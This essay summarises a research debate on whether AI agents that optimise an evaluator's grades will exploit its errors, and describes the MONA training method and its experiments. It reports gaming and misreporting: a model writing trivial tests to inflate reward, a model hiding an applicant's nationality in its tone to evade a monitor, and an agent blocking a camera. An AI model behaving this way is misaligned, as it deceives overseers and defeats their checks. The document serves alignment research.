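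Turner's argument is about what a finished agent is trying to do. He doesn't object to developers scoring an agent's behaviour during training, or to an agent that compares a few plans and picks the one it likes best. He also isn't describing an agent that breaks into the computer running the evaluator, since the evaluator could be an abstract rule, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it.

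### Diamonds and ratings of diamonds

In Turner's main example, developers want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. They build an evaluator, which he calls a grader, to estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. Then they train a generator to propose the plans with the highest grades. Write $D(p)$ for the number of diamonds that plan $p$ would really produce and $G(p)$ for its grade. The agent looks for the plan with the highest

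$$G(p) = D(p) + e(p)$$

where $e(p)$ is the grader's error. Even if training succeeds perfectly, the agent gains as much from a large error as from a large number of diamonds.

Turner expects that an agent that can search widely enough will choose plans the grader mistakenly rates highly. Suppose the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. Some long sequence of actions would probably confuse them so much that they stop early and write down a huge number. If the grader instead counts diamonds in a simulation of the world a century from now, the agent will look for plans whose outcomes the simulation gets wrong.

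Turner denies that ratings are just a slightly inaccurate version of the goal. He thinks that two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink ones and the other white, would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an agent that wanted high ratings would not. He notes that the problem is no easier for simple tasks, such as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, and concludes that the complexity of human values isn't the cause. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that nobody would train a secure one even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent.

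The argument has exceptions. A grader that approves only a few plans written down in advance gives the agent nothing to exploit, but it can't reward a good plan that nobody has thought of. Turner also expects little trouble when the agent chooses from a small set of actions.

To show the alternative, he imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about what she would rate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. At first the two boys act alike. Then the first boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans more highly if they involve spending time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, until the highest-rated plan has nothing to do with school. The second boy has no reason to exploit these flaws, because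 doing so wouldn't help him work hard or behave well.

### Values that steer the search

An agent like the second boy still has to compare plans, and its way of comparing them will contain mistakes. Turner's answer is that values are influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than targets for a search. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. If they stop salivating at the word "candy", they still like sweets. A grader that must withstand a search over every possible plan is much more fragile, since a single hugely overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

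An agent with such values can also choose what to think about next. Suppose it suspects that a plan contains an argument designed to mislead anyone who reads it. The agent might rate the plan very highly after studying it, but it can predict beforehand that studying it would lead to fewer diamonds, and so leave it alone. Turner sketches a program for such an agent:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing.
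2. Ask a learned generator for five changes to the current plan.
3. Predict the consequences of each change, and accept the first one that leads to more diamonds.
4. Repeat until the generator finds no further improvement, then carry out the plan, which may itself involve more planning.

Turner accepts that the agent will make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled pointed out that the second boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, which would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that the second boy would be trying to avoid such errors, whereas the first would be searching for them.

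### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that every proposal for aligning AI involves strong selection of plans, and that strong selection for something slightly wrong produces bad outcomes. Turner's story assumes that the mother instilled the right values. She might instead have raised a boy who values challenge, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse grades each time.

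Similarly, developers who can't always tell a real diamond from a picture of one may reward the agent for producing pictures. The agent then comes to value pictures, and it will pursue them competently without fooling itself. In Shah's view, having the agent aim directly at the goal replaces the question of whether it can trick the evaluator with the question of whether it has the intended values. He didn't find it obvious which approach would work better in practice.

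Shah argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, because those plans aren't random. If an agent regularly finds an excellent plan among three, most of the selection happened when it generated them, and that selection can also favor the wrong plans. This happens when reinforcement learning trains a generator against a faulty evaluator, which is how robot policies learned to open the wrong drawer.

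Shah was also surprised by Turner's program, which repeatedly changes a plan and keeps the changes that raise an evaluator's score, because it looked to him like the kind of agent Turner was warning against. Turner answered that the plan generators would differ. An agent trained to make diamonds would suggest better ways of making them, while one trained to get high grades would have learned tricks for getting them and might suggest studying the grader's code. Shah replied that the difference then comes from how each agent was trained, which Turner's argument had left out. Turner admitted that he had no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent. The exchange weakens the claim that one design is safe and the other doomed, because an outside observer might see the same search procedure in both.

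Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner's drafts, defended the distinction by arguing that an agent that seeks high grades needs both the intended motive and a grader it can't exploit, whereas an agent that values diamonds needs only the intended motive. Shah thought both requirements came from the same problem, the difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. In his view, developers who misjudge plans during training will reinforce the wrong motives. If they could judge plans accurately, they would already have a grader that is hard to exploit.

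Shah called his own argument loose and said its weak point was that mostly accurate judgements might be enough to instil a value, while a grader that an agent is trying to exploit might have to be almost perfect. The dispute depends heavily on how far apart these two accuracy requirements are, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Foster agreed that there was a deeper problem but thought it lay in the agent's reasoning. If developers could read an agent's reasons for favouring a plan, they could reward good reasons even when the plan itself was too complicated to assess. Shah was happy to count that as judging the plan accurately.

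He also thought that Turner had imagined weak graders. Someone who sees only the instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond can't tell whether the plan is harmful. A better grader would also see the reasoning behind the plan, and would reject any plan to search for the grader's own errors. It would only have to be right about the plans the agent could find, not every possible plan. But a more capable agent can find more plans, so a grader that is good enough now might not be good enough later. Shah answered that a good grader would reject plans to make the agent much smarter without also improving the grader. An agent with its own values would need similar caution, since becoming smarter might change those values.

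### Can an agent avoid fooling itself?

Some replies depended on exactly what the agent scores. Suppose an agent predicts a plan's outcome and then scores the prediction. It might want the predicted outcome to score highly, or it might want the real outcome to score highly. A plan that produces a wildly optimistic prediction achieves the first goal but fails the second. Foster pointed out that an agent with the second goal would use what it knows about its own errors to avoid plans that exploit them. He no longer considered it an agent that seeks high grades, even though it has an evaluator and uses it to choose plans.

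Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, described how this might work. An agent can treat "search through a huge number of plans and carry out the one I rate highest" as one more plan to evaluate. If it knows that its evaluator overrates some plans, it can predict that this search would find one of them and lead to a bad outcome. It would then give the search a low score and look for a better way to choose a plan.

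This is still mostly an aspiration for today's planners. In MPPI, for example, a temperature setting determines how hard the planner searches. Penalizing disagreement between models is only a crude substitute for an agent's knowledge of its own weaknesses.

Self-knowledge also protects only the goals the agent already has. Shah describes an agent that values diamonds and discovers a manufacturing process that saves energy but adds impurities. The agent has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and its search for efficiency favors a concept loose enough to include it, much as a search for high grades favors plans that the grader overrates. Foster replied that no part of the agent would benefit from a wrong answer, so it would take care to protect the concept. That care helps if the concept was right to begin with, but an agent that had learned to count clear quartz as diamond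 would protect that mistake just as carefully.

Steven Byrnes made this objection in more general terms. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an agent that values diamonds directly. The agent's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's, so a plan that the agent considers inventive may look like an exploit to the programmer. With a grader, the mismatch is between the programmer's idea and the grader's. Byrnes considers these the same problem. The agent that values diamonds directly seems free of conflict only because we are no longer considering the programmer.

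Byrnes also separated two claims that he thought Turner had conflated. The first is that every agent does what its evaluator favours, in the sense that people do what feels like a good idea to them, which is close to a tautology. The second is that the agent aims at high evaluations. Few people aim at the feeling itself and look for whatever produces the most of it, as a hedonist would. Turner agreed and said his writing had been unclear. He added a note explaining that he meant agents that mainly or only optimise the evaluator's output.

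Another commenter doubted that values would remain loose influences as an agent matured. If the hardworking boy moved to a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother and no school, his old habits would be of little use. To keep working, he would have to notice that he values hard work and make it an explicit goal. A very capable agent might do this with all its values, then search as hard as it could for plans that score well on the resulting goal. Others thought this unlikely, since people who adopt a strict moral theory rarely give up their ordinary attachments. Neither side could settle the point, because evidence about people is only weak evidence about a superintelligent AI.

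Turner and Shah argued at length but agreed on several points. Both thought that strong selection can find an evaluator's errors, and both expected that training with human feedback would usually produce agents with direct goals, even if the feedback took the form of grades. Shah wanted a reliable evaluator for training. He hadn't proposed building agents that seek high grades, but he thought the result might still be acceptable if the agent turned out to want the evaluator's approval.

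To make his case, Turner would have to show that developers can reliably instil a value without being able to judge every plan, and that the value survives as the agent becomes more capable. Shah would have to show that the evaluation errors that ruin a grade-seeking agent do comparable damage when developers use the same evaluations to instil values. He suggested looking for a failure that affects one design and has no equally likely counterpart in the other design.

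### Rewarding each step by foresight

Shah is the senior author of a training method that relies on evaluations of plans but limits what an agent can gain by exploiting them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For each action, it works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. An overseer, which can be a person, a trained model or a handwritten rule, judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
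3. Training reinforces the action according to this approval and any immediate reward. Rewards for later actions don't count.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. A learned value function passes credit for a successful exploit back to the actions that set it up, whereas the overseer's approval doesn't because it never depends on what happened after the action.

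In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of tests it passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get the full reward of 0.1, but the program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the program's reward to the tests' own reward, which credits the thorough tests with 0.8 and the trivial ones with 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the tests only with their own reward, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

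The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Ordinary training earned more reward, but its programs did worse on good tests the model had never seen. The models tried trivial tests under both methods, but MONA didn't reinforce them. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

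In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide on the loan. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

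The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without using the exploit.

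Farquhar and colleagues tried to extend the evidence to several agents, but the result was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders never settled into collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### What the approval may depend on

MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the result served as the approval. The model being trained learned again to hide the nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal.

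This is a problem for agents with world models, since simulating an action is an obvious way to estimate how useful it will be. If an overseer approves whatever ends well in an accurate simulation, the agent can again earn approval by preparing an exploit that the overseer doesn't recognise. A prediction market could have the same effect. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the application without knowing why the predicted reward was high. More accurate predictions can therefore make approval less safe if the overseer doesn't understand the reasons for them.

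The drawback of this safety is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In theory, this need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, an agent trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert, and if it equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal. Real overseers know less, and they can misjudge good moves. In 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because they thought that developers could still detect and correct most exploits.

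MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

Turner had listed agents that seek approval for each action among the designs to abandon, unless their set of actions is small. The *MONA* paper partly supports him. It proves that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a human overseer expect good results from it. An agent whose action is a few paragraphs of text has many ways to do this.

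However, the experiments support Shah's view that an evaluator doesn't have to withstand every possible plan. In the programming task, the grader never learned to recognise trivial tests as a problem. The exploit stopped being rewarded because training no longer credited the tests with the program's reward.

The experiments are weaker evidence about motives, because they measured what the agents did, not what they were trying to achieve. An agent could come to want approval for its own sake and plan many steps ahead to get it, even though training never rewarded this planning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave, and that an agent might pursue exploits because of a character its developers gave it by other means.
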